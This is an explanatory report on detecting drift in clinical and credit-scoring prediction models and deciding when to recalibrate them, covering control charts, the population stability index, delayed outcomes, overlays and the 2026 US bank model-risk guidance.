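| Strategy | Numbers estimated per update | Brier score, quarterly / two-yearly | AUROC, quarterly / two-yearly | Calibration slope, quarterly / two-yearly |
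|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| New intercept | 1 | 0.113 / 0.114 | 0.605 / 0.605 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| New intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 / 0.114 | 0.601 / 0.605 | 0.77 / 0.80 |
| Closed test | 7.2 on average, when quarterly | 0.116 / 0.114 | 0.575 / 0.602 | 0.12 / 0.58 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.118 / 0.114 | 0.570 / 0.601 | 0.02 / 0.57 |

Refitting the model every quarter produced a Brier score no better than that of a model that was never updated. An average quarter had 456 transplants and 60 deaths, or four deaths for each of the 15 numbers to be estimated. Recalibration worked with the same 60 deaths. Refitting matched recalibration only when given more data, either from longer intervals or from including older patients in each update, and it never did better.

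The closed test was supposed to prevent overfitting, but it selected a full refit at five of the 24 quarterly checks. Schnellinger and colleagues did not include the Vanderbilt test, so this result is not direct evidence against it.

The experiment probably overstated the benefits of recalibration and frequent updating. The model ranked patients poorly from the start, so better weights may not have helped much, and the main change was a general fall in deaths, which a new intercept corrects. The timing was also unrealistic. An update based on transplants from January to March 2010 was applied immediately to patients from April, although nobody could have known the first group's one-year survival until 2011. In real use, every update would have arrived at least a year later.

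### Why repeated checks need a stricter alarm

A team that checks its model every month faces a problem that a single evaluation does not have. Suppose the check is a test with a 5% false alarm rate. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years is

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

so the team would more likely than not end up repairing a healthy model. If successive checks share some of their patients, the tests are not independent and the chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Feng calls the result "over-updating", and poses the question that a team must answer each time: was last week's bad result a blip?

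The simplest remedy is to make each test stricter. A monthly false alarm rate of about 0.2% keeps the risk of a false alarm over two years at 5%, but the test then misses slow drift. Suppose the hospital from the opening section, whose model predicts 80 outcomes among 1,000 patients, sees 1,000 patients every month. The monthly count typically varies by about eight by chance. If better treatment lowers the true average to 72, an alarm that requires a shortfall of 24, three times the typical variation, would take 44 months on average to go off.

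Control charts, which factories have long used to catch machines going out of adjustment, do better by adding up small deviations. In a cumulative sum chart, zₜ is the shortfall in month t, measured in units of typical noise, and the running total is

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − 0.5)

The subtraction brings the total back toward zero after ordinary fluctuations, while a persistent shortfall keeps raising it. With an alarm at S = 4.77, the chart gives false alarms as often as the three-times-noise rule, about once every 740 months, but it detects the fall from 80 to 72 in about ten months instead of 44.

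Counting the total outcomes still misses errors that cancel out, such as when risk rises for one group and falls for another. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) uses a chart that can catch such errors. For a logistic regression, each patient contributes a "score" for every input, (y − p)x, where p is the predicted risk, y is the outcome and x is the input's value. The scores average zero on the training data. If the effect of one input changes, the average of its scores moves away from zero, even when the total number of outcomes matches the prediction. The chart tracks a moving average of all the scores, with more weight on recent cases, and raises an alarm when the average crosses a control limit.

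That limit is hard to set. The earlier method split the initial data, fitting the model on one part and setting the limit on the other. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* replaces the split with repeated random draws, so the model can learn from all the data and the false alarm rate comes closer to its target. The gain is largest for small samples and very low false alarm rates, where a hospital would need it.

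### A detector that also supplies the data for the repair

Many hospitals recalibrate or refit their models on a fixed schedule rather than deciding when to raise an alarm. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) called such schedules inefficient and sometimes detrimental when it announced an alternative, a detector that compares predictions with outcomes as they arrive. Davis (2019) had developed the approach in a doctoral dissertation, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*.

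The detector's first component is a calibration curve that moves. It converts the model's prediction p into q, the current estimate of the true risk:

logit q = a + b logit p

At the start a = 0 and b = 1, so q equals p. Whenever an outcome y arrives, the software nudges both numbers:

a ← a + η(y − q)

b ← b + η(y − q) logit p

Here η is a small step size, which the real system adjusts automatically. With η fixed at 0.01, a patient rated at 20% who does not have the outcome lowers a by 0.002, and one who does raises a by 0.008. If 20% is correct, four small steps down cancel one larger step up, and the curve stays roughly where it is. If the true risk is 10%, there are nine steps down for each step up, and the curve moves down until it matches the true risk.

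The gap between p and q measures how wrong the model seems to be for each patient. The second component, an algorithm called adaptive windowing or Adwin, watches these gaps. It keeps a window of recent values, tries many ways of cutting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares the averages. In the basic version, for values between 0 and 1, the difference must exceed

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), with m = n₀n₁/(n₀ + n₁)

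where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their sum and δ is the tolerated rate of false alarms. The n inside the logarithm raises the bar as the window grows, because a longer window offers more places to cut and so more chances of a false alarm. With 5,000 values on each side and δ = 0.05, the bar is 0.052, or about five percentage points. That would be useless for an outcome as rare as death after surgery, but practical versions take account of how much the values vary and can react to smaller changes.

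When Adwin finds a significant difference, it drops the older part of the window. The Vanderbilt version does this only when calibration has worsened. The remaining patients come from after the change, so their data can be used directly in the 2019 test to choose a repair. A fixed schedule provides no way to decide which data are still relevant.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, ran the detector and the test together on 1,739,666 operations at VA facilities. They trained random forests on 2013 data to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then replayed the data from 2014 to 2023. The detector and the test led to two recalibrations of the model for deaths, six for readmissions and four for pneumonia. A quarterly schedule would have meant nearly 40 for each model. Two of the readmission recalibrations and two of the pneumonia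 recalibrations came in 2020, when the pandemic disturbed outcome rates.

The repairs stabilised calibration for deaths and pneumonia but did not restore accuracy, the share of patients whom the model classified correctly at a fixed threshold. For readmissions they restored both calibration and accuracy, but the model's sensitivity fell below its starting value, probably because readmissions had dropped from 9.3% to 7.3% of cases. Correcting the predictions downwards leaves fewer patients above the old 8.8% threshold, so the model flags fewer of those who do return. A team that recalibrates a model should therefore reconsider its alert threshold as well. Davis and colleagues used the test to compare only the original model and three forms of recalibration, so refitting was not an option.

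They also followed the results by race and sex. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell further for Black patients than for white patients, and the updates improved it for both groups but did not close the new gap. The model's calibration had worsened for men and held steady for women, so the updates helped men more. About nine in ten of the operations were on men, so a detector run on all patients together mostly reflects the results for men. A group's calibration can worsen without changing the overall figures much. Running a separate detector for each group addresses this but brings back the problems of small samples and repeated tests.

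Even a correct alarm can have a harmless explanation. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a model that Vanderbilt uses to predict suicidal thoughts or attempts. During the model's first year, staff had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the number jumped to 136 because the hospital had begun applying the model to a much broader population. Among the original kind of patients, it was still only 22. Retraining would have been the wrong first response, though the hospital did have to decide whether finding one case was worth screening 136 people.

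### When staff prevent the outcome

In the VA replay, nobody was using the models' predictions to treat patients. In live use, clinicians usually are, and when they prevent a predicted outcome, the prediction looks like a false alarm, as in the earlier example of the child whose nurses changed the medicine.

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 800 have a 5% risk and 200 have a 20% risk, and the model predicts both correctly. Staff treat the 200 patients it flags, and the treatment halves their risk, so 60 outcomes occur instead of 80. The ratio of observed to predicted outcomes drops to 0.75 and the AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.57, although the model is as good as before. If the treatment cut their risk to 5%, the AUROC would be 0.5, the same as for guessing.

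Any automatic repair would then do damage. A new intercept fitted to these patients lowers the 5% predictions to 3.7% and the 20% predictions to about 15%, both too low for untreated patients. A refit lowers the high-risk group's predicted risk to 10%. If the alert threshold is 15%, the refitted model stops flagging these patients, staff stop treating them, and 40 of the 200 have the outcome instead of 20. The next refit raises their predicted risk above the threshold again, and the cycle repeats.

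The cleanest remedy is to withhold alerts for a random sample of flagged patients and evaluate the model on them. Suppose the hospital withholds one alert in ten, or 20 a month. After a year it has 240 such patients and about 48 outcomes, enough to estimate their risk with a relative standard error of 13%. But treatment would have prevented the outcome in 24 of those patients. Few ethics committees would accept that when the outcome is serious and the treatment is known to work, though it may be defensible when the benefit of the alert is still in doubt.

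Statistical adjustment avoids withholding care but depends on assumptions that are hard to check. It compares the model's predictions with outcomes among flagged patients who went untreated. Staff probably left these patients untreated because they looked well, so they will have fewer outcomes than the model predicts. Giving more weight to those who resemble the treated patients corrects for this, provided that the records contain everything that influenced the decision to treat. Records rarely include a nurse's impression at the bedside. The more flagged patients staff treat, the fewer untreated ones remain to compare, and if staff treat them all, the adjustment is impossible.

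A hospital can still check calibration among patients below the alert threshold, because no alert changed their care, but the model matters least for those patients. It can also record who was treated and model the risk with and without treatment, but this again requires some patients of each kind to go untreated. Davis and colleagues listed biased outcome feedback among the unsolved problems in model maintenance.

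They also described Vanderbilt's use of LACE+, a model of readmission within 30 days, to judge the quality of its care. After two and a half years without a clear trend, the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions seemed to decline. As with EuroSCORE, the ratio alone could not show whether care had improved or the predictions had become too high. Recalibrating the model would erase the evidence of any improvement.

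### How often to update, and at what cost

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers study an outcome that changed within months and that hospitals could observe within weeks. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicted 28-day survival, using the records of 34,912 COVID-19 patients at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. After every 500 new patients, the system checked its predictions for the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the integrated calibration index, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, exceeded 0.03.

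Survival rose from 77.0% among the early patients to 89.1% among the 25,677 later ones. Without updates, the main model's calibration index over the later period was 0.119. A new intercept alone reduced it to 0.021, a new intercept and slope to 0.016, and re-estimating the weights to 0.014. The AUROC was about 0.75 or 0.76 with or without updates. The uncorrected error of 0.119 is close to the 12-point rise in survival, which suggests that nearly all of it came from a change in the general level of risk and explains why a new intercept alone removed most of it.

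Boosted decision trees, a more flexible machine-learning method, did little better without updates, at 0.109, but a new intercept alone brought this down to 0.015. Dynamic logistic regression, the continuous updating that Hickey and colleagues had preferred for heart surgery, scored 0.024, slightly worse than a logistic regression model that was simply recalibrated. Levy and colleagues chose recalibration for all three of their models, partly because it needs fewer patients.

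Their trigger depends on the size of the error, whereas Adwin's significance test depends on the strength of the evidence that an error exists. A significance test can flag a trivial drift in a dataset as large as the VA's and miss a serious one in a small hospital's data. A sensible alarm should probably require both a large enough error and strong enough evidence.

Any update must also strike a balance between recent data and plentiful data. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, point out that a model built on five years of steadily changing data is calibrated to the middle of that period, so it is out of date on the first day. The same reasoning gives a rough rule for how far back a new intercept should look. Let r be the yearly drift in the log-odds, D the number of outcomes a year and T the length of the window in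 years. The average case is T/2 years old, which causes an error of rT/2, while chance adds a variance of about 1/(DT). The total squared error,

r²T²/4 + 1/(DT)

is smallest when T = (2/(r²D))^(1/3). With EuroSCORE's drift of about 7% a year, a hospital with 25 deaths a year should use the last two and a half years, and a national registry with 900 deaths should use the last nine months. If the drift were ten times as fast, the single hospital's best window would shrink to between six and seven months and would hold only about 14 deaths. Small hospitals are therefore worst placed just when conditions change quickly, and pooling data with others may be their only good option.

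The work each update requires also limits how often a model should be updated. Suppose that an update takes K hours, including repeating all the pre-release checks, and that the monthly harm from drift grows by the equivalent of c hours with each month since the last update. If T is now the number of months between updates, the average monthly total is K/T + cT/2 hours, which is lowest at T = √(2K/c). If K is 40 and c is 5, the best interval is four months. If updates took four times as much work, the best interval would only double. c is hard to estimate because worse calibration does harm only when it changes a decision. For example, if the alert threshold is 15%, a patient whose predicted risk slips from 40% to 35% still gets the same alert.

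Jenkins and colleagues compare four approaches to updating a model. A model that is never updated takes few resources and is easy to explain, but it can soon become miscalibrated. Yearly updates, as for the British heart-disease score QRISK, are fairly simple but let the model drift in between. Updating in response to monitoring avoids unnecessary work, but it needs a steady supply of outcome data and people who can act on an alarm. A model that updates with every new patient reacts fastest and may need the least manual labour, but only the next patient is available to test each version. It can also give the same person a different risk from one day to the next when nothing about that person has changed, and a doctor would have to explain why.

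## Credit scores: watching a model whose results arrive late

The detectors and repairs that Davis and colleagues tested on Veterans Affairs records all need recent outcomes. A hospital knows within 30 days whether a surgical patient has died or been readmitted, but a lender waits a year or more to learn whether it was right to approve a loan. In the meantime, the lender can watch who applies, what scores they get and a few early signs of trouble.

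### Why outcomes are late or missing

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts. Lenders turn it into a probability of default, often with a logistic regression called a scorecard, which assigns points to each fact about a customer. Default usually means three missed payments within 12 months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). Predicted probabilities of 1% to 10% are common. Banks use these probabilities to decide who gets credit, what to charge and how much to set aside for losses. If a bank takes on 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5%, it should expect five defaults, but it has to wait a year for the full count.

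*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait the "blind period". It is costly because lending continues. Suppose a lender makes 1,000 loans a month at a predicted default risk of 5%, and the true risk rises to 7.5%. By the time the first month's loans have a full year of outcomes, the lender has made another 12,000 loans, and about 300 more of those will default than the model predicts.

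The delay also affects refitting, because even a scorecard refitted today uses data from people who applied at least a year ago. If the odds of default drift by about 7% a year, as the odds of death did for EuroSCORE, the delay alone makes the new model's odds about 7% wrong, and no choice of data window can remove that error.

Lenders therefore look for early signs. They can compare the share of new borrowers who have missed a payment within three months with the share of earlier borrowers who had done so by the same point. This early count misses borrowers who run into trouble later, such as those who lose a job in month eight. In guidance written with the Federal Reserve, the OCC (2011), which supervises America's national banks, advises banks whose outcomes are slow to arrive to use such "early warning" metrics from shortly after a model's launch and still do the full comparison later.

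The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, because they got no loan to repay. A scorecard could therefore be too harsh on some group for years without this showing up in any monitoring report.

Statisticians try to fill this gap with "reject inference". The simplest version assumes that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same score. This is probably too optimistic, because loan officers who approve someone below the cut-off often have a good reason that the score leaves out. Lenders can also buy data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders, or approve a random sample of people they would normally refuse. If a lender approves 200 such people and 40 default, it learns that their risk is about 20%, give or take three points. At £3,000 per default, the sample costs £120,000, minus the interest from the other 160 borrowers. Approving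 a random sample resembles a hospital withholding alerts from some patients, though the main cost here is money. Some of the 40 who default may also end up worse off than if the lender had refused them.

### The population stability index

While they wait for outcomes, most lenders check whether their current customers resemble the ones on whom they built the model. The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The lender divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share at development, p, with its share now, q:

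PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. In an invented example, applicants shift from the low-risk band to the high-risk band.

| Score band | Share at development (p) | Share now (q) | (q − p) ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
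| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

Lenders customarily leave a model alone when its PSI is below 0.10, investigate when it is between 0.10 and 0.25, and may rebuild the model when it is higher. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these limits to an example in a 1994 book by Lewis, who did not derive them from any size of shift or error rate. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) also found that lenders use them without reference to how often they cause false alarms or missed changes.

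With a PSI of 0.063, the example needs no action. But suppose the three bands have default rates of 1%, 4% and 10%. The expected default rate then rises by about a quarter, from 3.7% to 4.6%, and most lenders would want to know that. If the shares moved further, to 30%, 30% and 40%, expected defaults would be up by almost half from the original level, but the PSI would be only 0.24. The index also doesn't show whether risk has risen or fallen. If the labels of the low-risk and high-risk bands were swapped, the same movement would give the same 0.063, although expected defaults would fall.

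Small samples also inflate the PSI. When nothing has changed, n times the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n is the number of people and B the number of bands. Chance alone therefore produces an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n. For 50 borrowers in ten bands, that is 0.18, well above the limit for investigation. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, 24% of such samples reached 0.25 even though the population had not changed. The team cites reports from three South African banks that have some portfolios with fewer than 100 borrowers.

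The team also simulated a real shift with a true index of 0.10. With ten bands, the PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 people and in 0.03% of samples of 500. Potgieter and colleagues count the second figure as a failure to detect change. That seems a little harsh, since the true value is well below 0.25 and larger samples give a better estimate of it. The stronger objection is that the size of the portfolio determines whether the same shift leads to a rebuild.

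An ordinary significance test has the opposite weakness, because a large sample makes even trivial changes significant. Chance would produce a PSI of 0.063 or more about one time in five among 50 applicants, but practically never among 10,000. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the male share of a customer base of 100,000 rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although few lenders would care about the difference.

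Potgieter and colleagues propose that the lender first decide how large a shift it can tolerate, then test whether the real shift exceeds it. In the example, if no band's share moves by more than five percentage points, the average predicted default rate can't move by more than 0.05 × (1% + 4% + 10%), or 0.75 percentage points. Managers can discuss whether a change of that size matters to the business, which is hard to do with a PSI of 0.10.

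Lenders still need to find out why a PSI is high. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a bad sign. When a new lender checks everyone's file for a marketing campaign, every potential customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Real changes can also offset each other when one input pushes scores up and another pushes them down. Lenders therefore need to check each input as well as the final score.

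The choice of baseline also affects which changes a monitor detects. ING Bank's open-source monitoring tool, described in *popmon* (Brugman, Sostak and colleagues, 2022), gives green, yellow or red alerts when inputs or predictions move outside their usual range. It can compare each week's data with the original training data or with the ten most recent periods. Comparing with recent periods may miss a slow trend, because each week looks much like the one before. Comparing with the training data catches the trend but may raise alarms about ordinary changes such as inflation.

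### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

The PSI measures how much the applicants have changed, but a lender wants to know how well the model is working. Lenders can use several methods to try to estimate this before the outcomes arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains one of them, importance weighting, which takes old cases with known outcomes and gives more weight to those that resemble current ones. In the three-band example, an old borrower in the low-risk band gets a weight of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, one in the medium band keeps a weight of 1, and one in the high-risk band gets 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The weighted default rate is 4.6%. The lender can reweight the model's past errors in the same way to estimate its current performance.

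Confidence-based performance estimation needs only the model's own probabilities. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, treat each prediction as a coin with a known bias and work out how many should come up wrong. Take 1,000 applicants in the new mix, of whom the lender approves the 700 in the low-risk and medium-risk bands. Adding up their probabilities gives

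400 × 0.01 + 300 × 0.04 = 16

expected defaults, so about 97.7% of the approvals should turn out well. The method also gives a range for luck, in this case roughly 8 to 24 defaults. Kivimäki and colleagues prove that such estimates are right on average and converge on the truth as cases accumulate, provided that the model is perfectly calibrated on the new data.

That condition is what a lender needs to check. Suppose a recession doubles everyone's risk without changing anything on their applications. Of the 700 approved, 32 will default, but the method still predicts 16, with an upper limit of 24. The range accounts only for chance and assumes the probabilities are right. Solozobov calls this a "fundamental circularity" and notes that the performance estimates are typically too high when an accurate one matters most. If risks had halved instead, the method would have made the lender's approvals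 look worse than they were.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method that relaxes part of the assumption by adapting to a changing mix of cases. It outperformed the alternatives on more than 900 combinations of census data and models. But it is designed for covariate shift, where the risk for given inputs stays the same, and the lender cannot confirm from the inputs alone that it faces this kind of shift.

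*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) compares covariate shift with label shift to explain why old data and new inputs alone can't establish a model's error rate. In a label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the people who have it look the same as before, and so do those who don't. Kivimäki and colleagues give the example of a disease that spreads during an epidemic. The same data can fit either kind of shift, and each implies a different error rate, so any method that gives the right answer for one must give a wrong answer for the other.

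In the three-band example, different assumptions about what changed give very different default rates. If the mix of applicants has changed but each band's risk has not, the new default rate is 4.6%. If instead defaulters and repayers each keep their old spread across the bands, and only the proportion of defaulters has risen, a default rate of 31% would produce shares of about 40%, 31% and 30%. With 1,000 applicants, the lender couldn't distinguish these from the 40%, 30% and 30% it observes. It would reject 31% as absurd, but only because of knowledge about lending that isn't in the scores.

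Experiments have confirmed this limit. Solozobov introduced artificial shifts into about 590,000 card transactions and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days before the outcomes arrived. A combination of indirect signals detected every covariate shift and every mixed shift, but missed the concept shift that left the inputs unchanged. Such a shift is realistic in fraud detection, because criminals try to make their transactions look like everyone else's. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests an alarm for TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. Artificial concept shifts cut accuracy by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of ten datasets the alarm responded almost exactly as it did with no shift. It did respond to changes in how common each outcome was, which barely affected accuracy.

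In a real recession, the mix of applicants would probably change too, so an input monitor may well raise an alert. The lender would still not know how much of the model's loss of accuracy the monitor had detected.

### Payment holidays in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic changed both borrowers' circumstances and how lenders recorded them. From March 2020, British lenders offered payment holidays on mortgages and other debts without recording them as missed payments. In the United States, the CARES Act required lenders that granted such relief to keep reporting an account as up to date if it had been so before. These measures were meant to protect people from lasting damage to their credit records, but they also kept many missed payments out of the files, and missed payments are among the most informative inputs to a credit score.

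Suppose 1,000 people have clean credit files and the same score. 900 are paying normally and have a 4% risk of default, while 100 are on a payment holiday and have a 25% risk. The average risk is 6.1%, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second. Without the holiday, some of the 100 would have missed payments and dropped into a lower score band. Their own lender knows they have stopped paying, but another lender that sees only the credit file may not.

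Payment holidays also distorted the outcomes. Borrowers who couldn't pay but had permission to skip payments did not count as defaulters, so the records for 2020 contain people in serious difficulty labelled as good customers. A scorecard trained on those records would underestimate how much losing income raises the risk of default. The lender could leave that year out or mark the affected accounts, but only if someone had recorded who was on a payment holiday and when.

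The average FICO score, the most widely used credit score in America, rose from 703 in 2019 to 710 in 2020, according to the credit bureau Experian, even though US unemployment reached nearly 15% during the crisis that year. Government payments and lower spending also helped many people reduce their card debts, so some of them really had become safer borrowers, at least while the support lasted. The rise therefore doesn't measure how far scores had diverged from actual risk.

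The best evidence on how banks' models coped with the pandemic is a Bank of England survey from August 2020. It covered 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets (Bank of England, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models*, 2021). About 35% of them, or roughly nine banks, reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine-learning models (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, 2020). Bholat and colleagues thought large movements in unemployment and mortgage relief were the likely cause, and noted that these had also forced banks to recalibrate traditional models.

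The survey had no question about how much accuracy the models had lost, and it covered fraud detection and customer service as well as credit. It was also taken in August 2020, when a loan made in March was five months old, so no bank could have had a full year of outcomes for pandemic lending. Some of the other 65% may have had damaged credit models without knowing it. The Bank of England concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring and validation, but checking more often would not have made the defaults arrive sooner.

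Lenders seldom learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, but a British relief scheme for small businesses, Bounce Back Loans, may have produced some evidence. The government guaranteed the whole loan, and Bholat and colleagues write that lenders did not assess the borrower's creditworthiness. The banks therefore lent to some businesses that they would normally have refused, and could later see whether these repaid. The results would be hard to apply to ordinary lending, since both the guarantee and the pandemic may have affected repayment.

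### Overlays

Lenders that no longer trusted their models, but had no outcomes yet to refit them with, could apply overlays, which are manual corrections to a model's output. Banks used overlays widely in 2020 when estimating how much money to set aside for loan losses. Models driven by unemployment could predict many defaults that government support was preventing, while models driven by missed payments could predict too few. Staff had to decide whether to raise or lower the predictions, and by how much.

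For example, a bank has lent £1 billion and its model predicts that it will lose 2% of that, or £20 million. Customers on payment holidays owe a tenth of the money, and the staff judge that their loss rate will be 6%. They therefore add an overlay of £4 million, which is the extra four percentage points on £100 million. A year may pass before anyone can check the 6% estimate.

An overlay can be useful because people know things that the training data do not contain, such as a new relief scheme, but it risks becoming permanent. The OCC warned in 2011 that adjustments which start out cautious may not stay so, and that relying on caution can discourage a bank from improving the model. It advised banks to record when staff override a model and to analyse how those decisions turn out. If the overrides consistently do better than the model, the model probably needs revision. In the example, the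 bank would keep both forecasts, £20 million and £24 million, and compare them with the eventual loss. The staff could do better once by luck, but a series of comparisons would show whether their judgement improves the forecasts.

### Student loans return to American credit files

Credit bureaus received the missing information about federal student loans in the United States years later and all at once. The government suspended payments in March 2020 and required them again from October 2023, but it did not report missed payments to the bureaus for another year. Loans that went unpaid after that began to appear on credit files as seriously late in early 2025. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the share of student debt reported as at least 90 days late rose from under 1% in the last quarter of 2024 to nearly 8% in the first quarter of 2025. More than 2.2 million borrowers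 with newly reported missed payments lost over 100 points from their credit scores.

Many of these borrowers had been struggling or not paying before their scores fell. The change in 2025 was largely in the reporting. A lender that monitored its applicants with the PSI would have seen people move into riskier bands and might have concluded that its customers had suddenly become riskier, when some of their earlier scores had been misleadingly high.

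It is less clear whether the new, lower scores were accurate. Before the pandemic, a seriously late student loan was a strong sign that the borrower would fall behind on other debts. After a suspension of more than three years, some borrowers may have missed payments because they had lost track of the loan or did not know which company now collected it. Such a late payment probably predicts less about whether they will pay a credit card bill. Lenders could find out by tracking these borrowers' other debts, but that again takes about a year.

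### The 2026 guidance for American banks

On April 17, 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on models, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance, SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It covers the whole maintenance cycle but in much less detail than the old guidance, and it ties the amount of work to how complex a model is and how much depends on it.

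Before releasing a model, banks should test whether it works as intended. The tests may use cases left out of development, data from another period, or different assumptions. Validation, a critical review of the model's design and results, should normally come before first use. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely.

After release, banks should compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, a step the guidance calls outcomes analysis. They should also monitor whether changes in products, customers or markets have affected the model. If errors persist beyond a bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop the model. The Federal Reserve also names overlays as a possible response when a model no longer performs as expected.

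None of this is enforceable. The guidance states that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although in a footnote the agencies reserve the right to act against unsafe practices or legal violations that result from poor model management. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is narrower, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Supervisors could therefore still act against a bank whose neglected scorecard causes large losses, but probably only after the losses have become visible.

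*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, compares the two texts and lists what the agencies removed. The table shows the changes that matter most for a model whose results arrive late.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks for which it is most relevant | Over $1 billion in assets | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | Every model at least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
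| Slow outcomes | Early warning metrics as well as full back-testing | No discussion of early warning metrics |
| Staff overrides | Banks track them and analyse the results | No discussion of override analysis |
| Adjusted models | Banks test old and new versions side by side | No discussion of parallel testing |
| Independent review | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |

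The case for a shorter text is that examiners and banks had come to treat the old one as a checklist. Orrick reports complaints that it was applied more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. A yearly review of a simple model that affects few decisions may well waste staff time that could go to a more important model. Large banks have also spent years building their monitoring programmes and have financial reasons to keep them.

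For credit scores, though, the deletions include some of the most useful advice. Early warning metrics give a lender some evidence during the year before the full outcomes arrive, and override analysis helps it find out whether an overlay works. Banks can still use both. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, which leaves lenders with only the general text. That text now defines a model as a "complex" quantitative method and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. A scorecard should still count as a model because its weights come from a regression, even though the employee using it only adds up points.

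## Robustness checks before release: what experiments show they can predict

A lender may wait a year to learn whether its scorecard still works. Robustness checks before release avoid that wait by using past cases with known outcomes, but they are informative only if the shift they test resembles one that later occurs.

### Five checks and the question each answers

Developers usually set aside a random share of their data and test the model on it. Five further checks address questions that this test leaves open.

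| Check | Question | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on a later period | Would last year's model have worked this year? | The effect of a change that no past year contained |
| Testing at another site | Does the model depend on one hospital's patients and habits? | Whether the next site resembles the tested one |
| Altering the inputs on purpose | How do predictions move when one known thing changes? | The effect of changes nobody thought of |
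| Searching for the worst-served subgroup | Does a good average hide a group for whom the model fails? | Performance in groups too small to measure |
| A silent run on live data | Does the model work on data as they actually arrive? | What happens once staff act on the alerts |

Developers often test on a later period only once, by training a model on older data and scoring it on the newest. *Drift Happens* (2026) describes a fuller test, the temporal drift matrix. The tester divides the history into periods, trains one model on all the data up to the end of each period, and scores every model on every period. The scores on periods after a model's training data show how fast its performance declines. If AUROC falls by 0.01 in the first year after training and by a total of 0.05 by the third, a yearly refit is probably enough.

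Testers who alter a model's inputs should compare each patient's prediction before and after the change, because lost and gained alerts can cancel out in the total number of alerts. Testers can also alter inputs to imitate faults in a live system. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* simulates a slow data feed in a dataset of trips by counting only the trips that had finished before an earlier cutoff.

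Searching for the worst-served subgroup easily produces false alarms. If a model's true detection rate is 80% in each of 20 groups, and each group has 100 cases, chance alone will typically make the worst group's rate look like 72% or 73%. One safeguard is to shuffle the group labels at random many times and see how large a gap appears by chance. Another is to confirm the gap on fresh data.

### Models with equal scores that behave differently

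Even a large and careful ordinary test may not distinguish between the different models a training procedure could produce. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Which one a team gets then depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights.

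Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others at the start, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

so the first weeks of data reveal only this difference. With β = 0.5 and D = 4, the rate is 0.25 a day, and with β = 0.35 and D = 10 it is also 0.25. Both versions fit the early data equally well. But the first implies that about 15% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second implies 36%.

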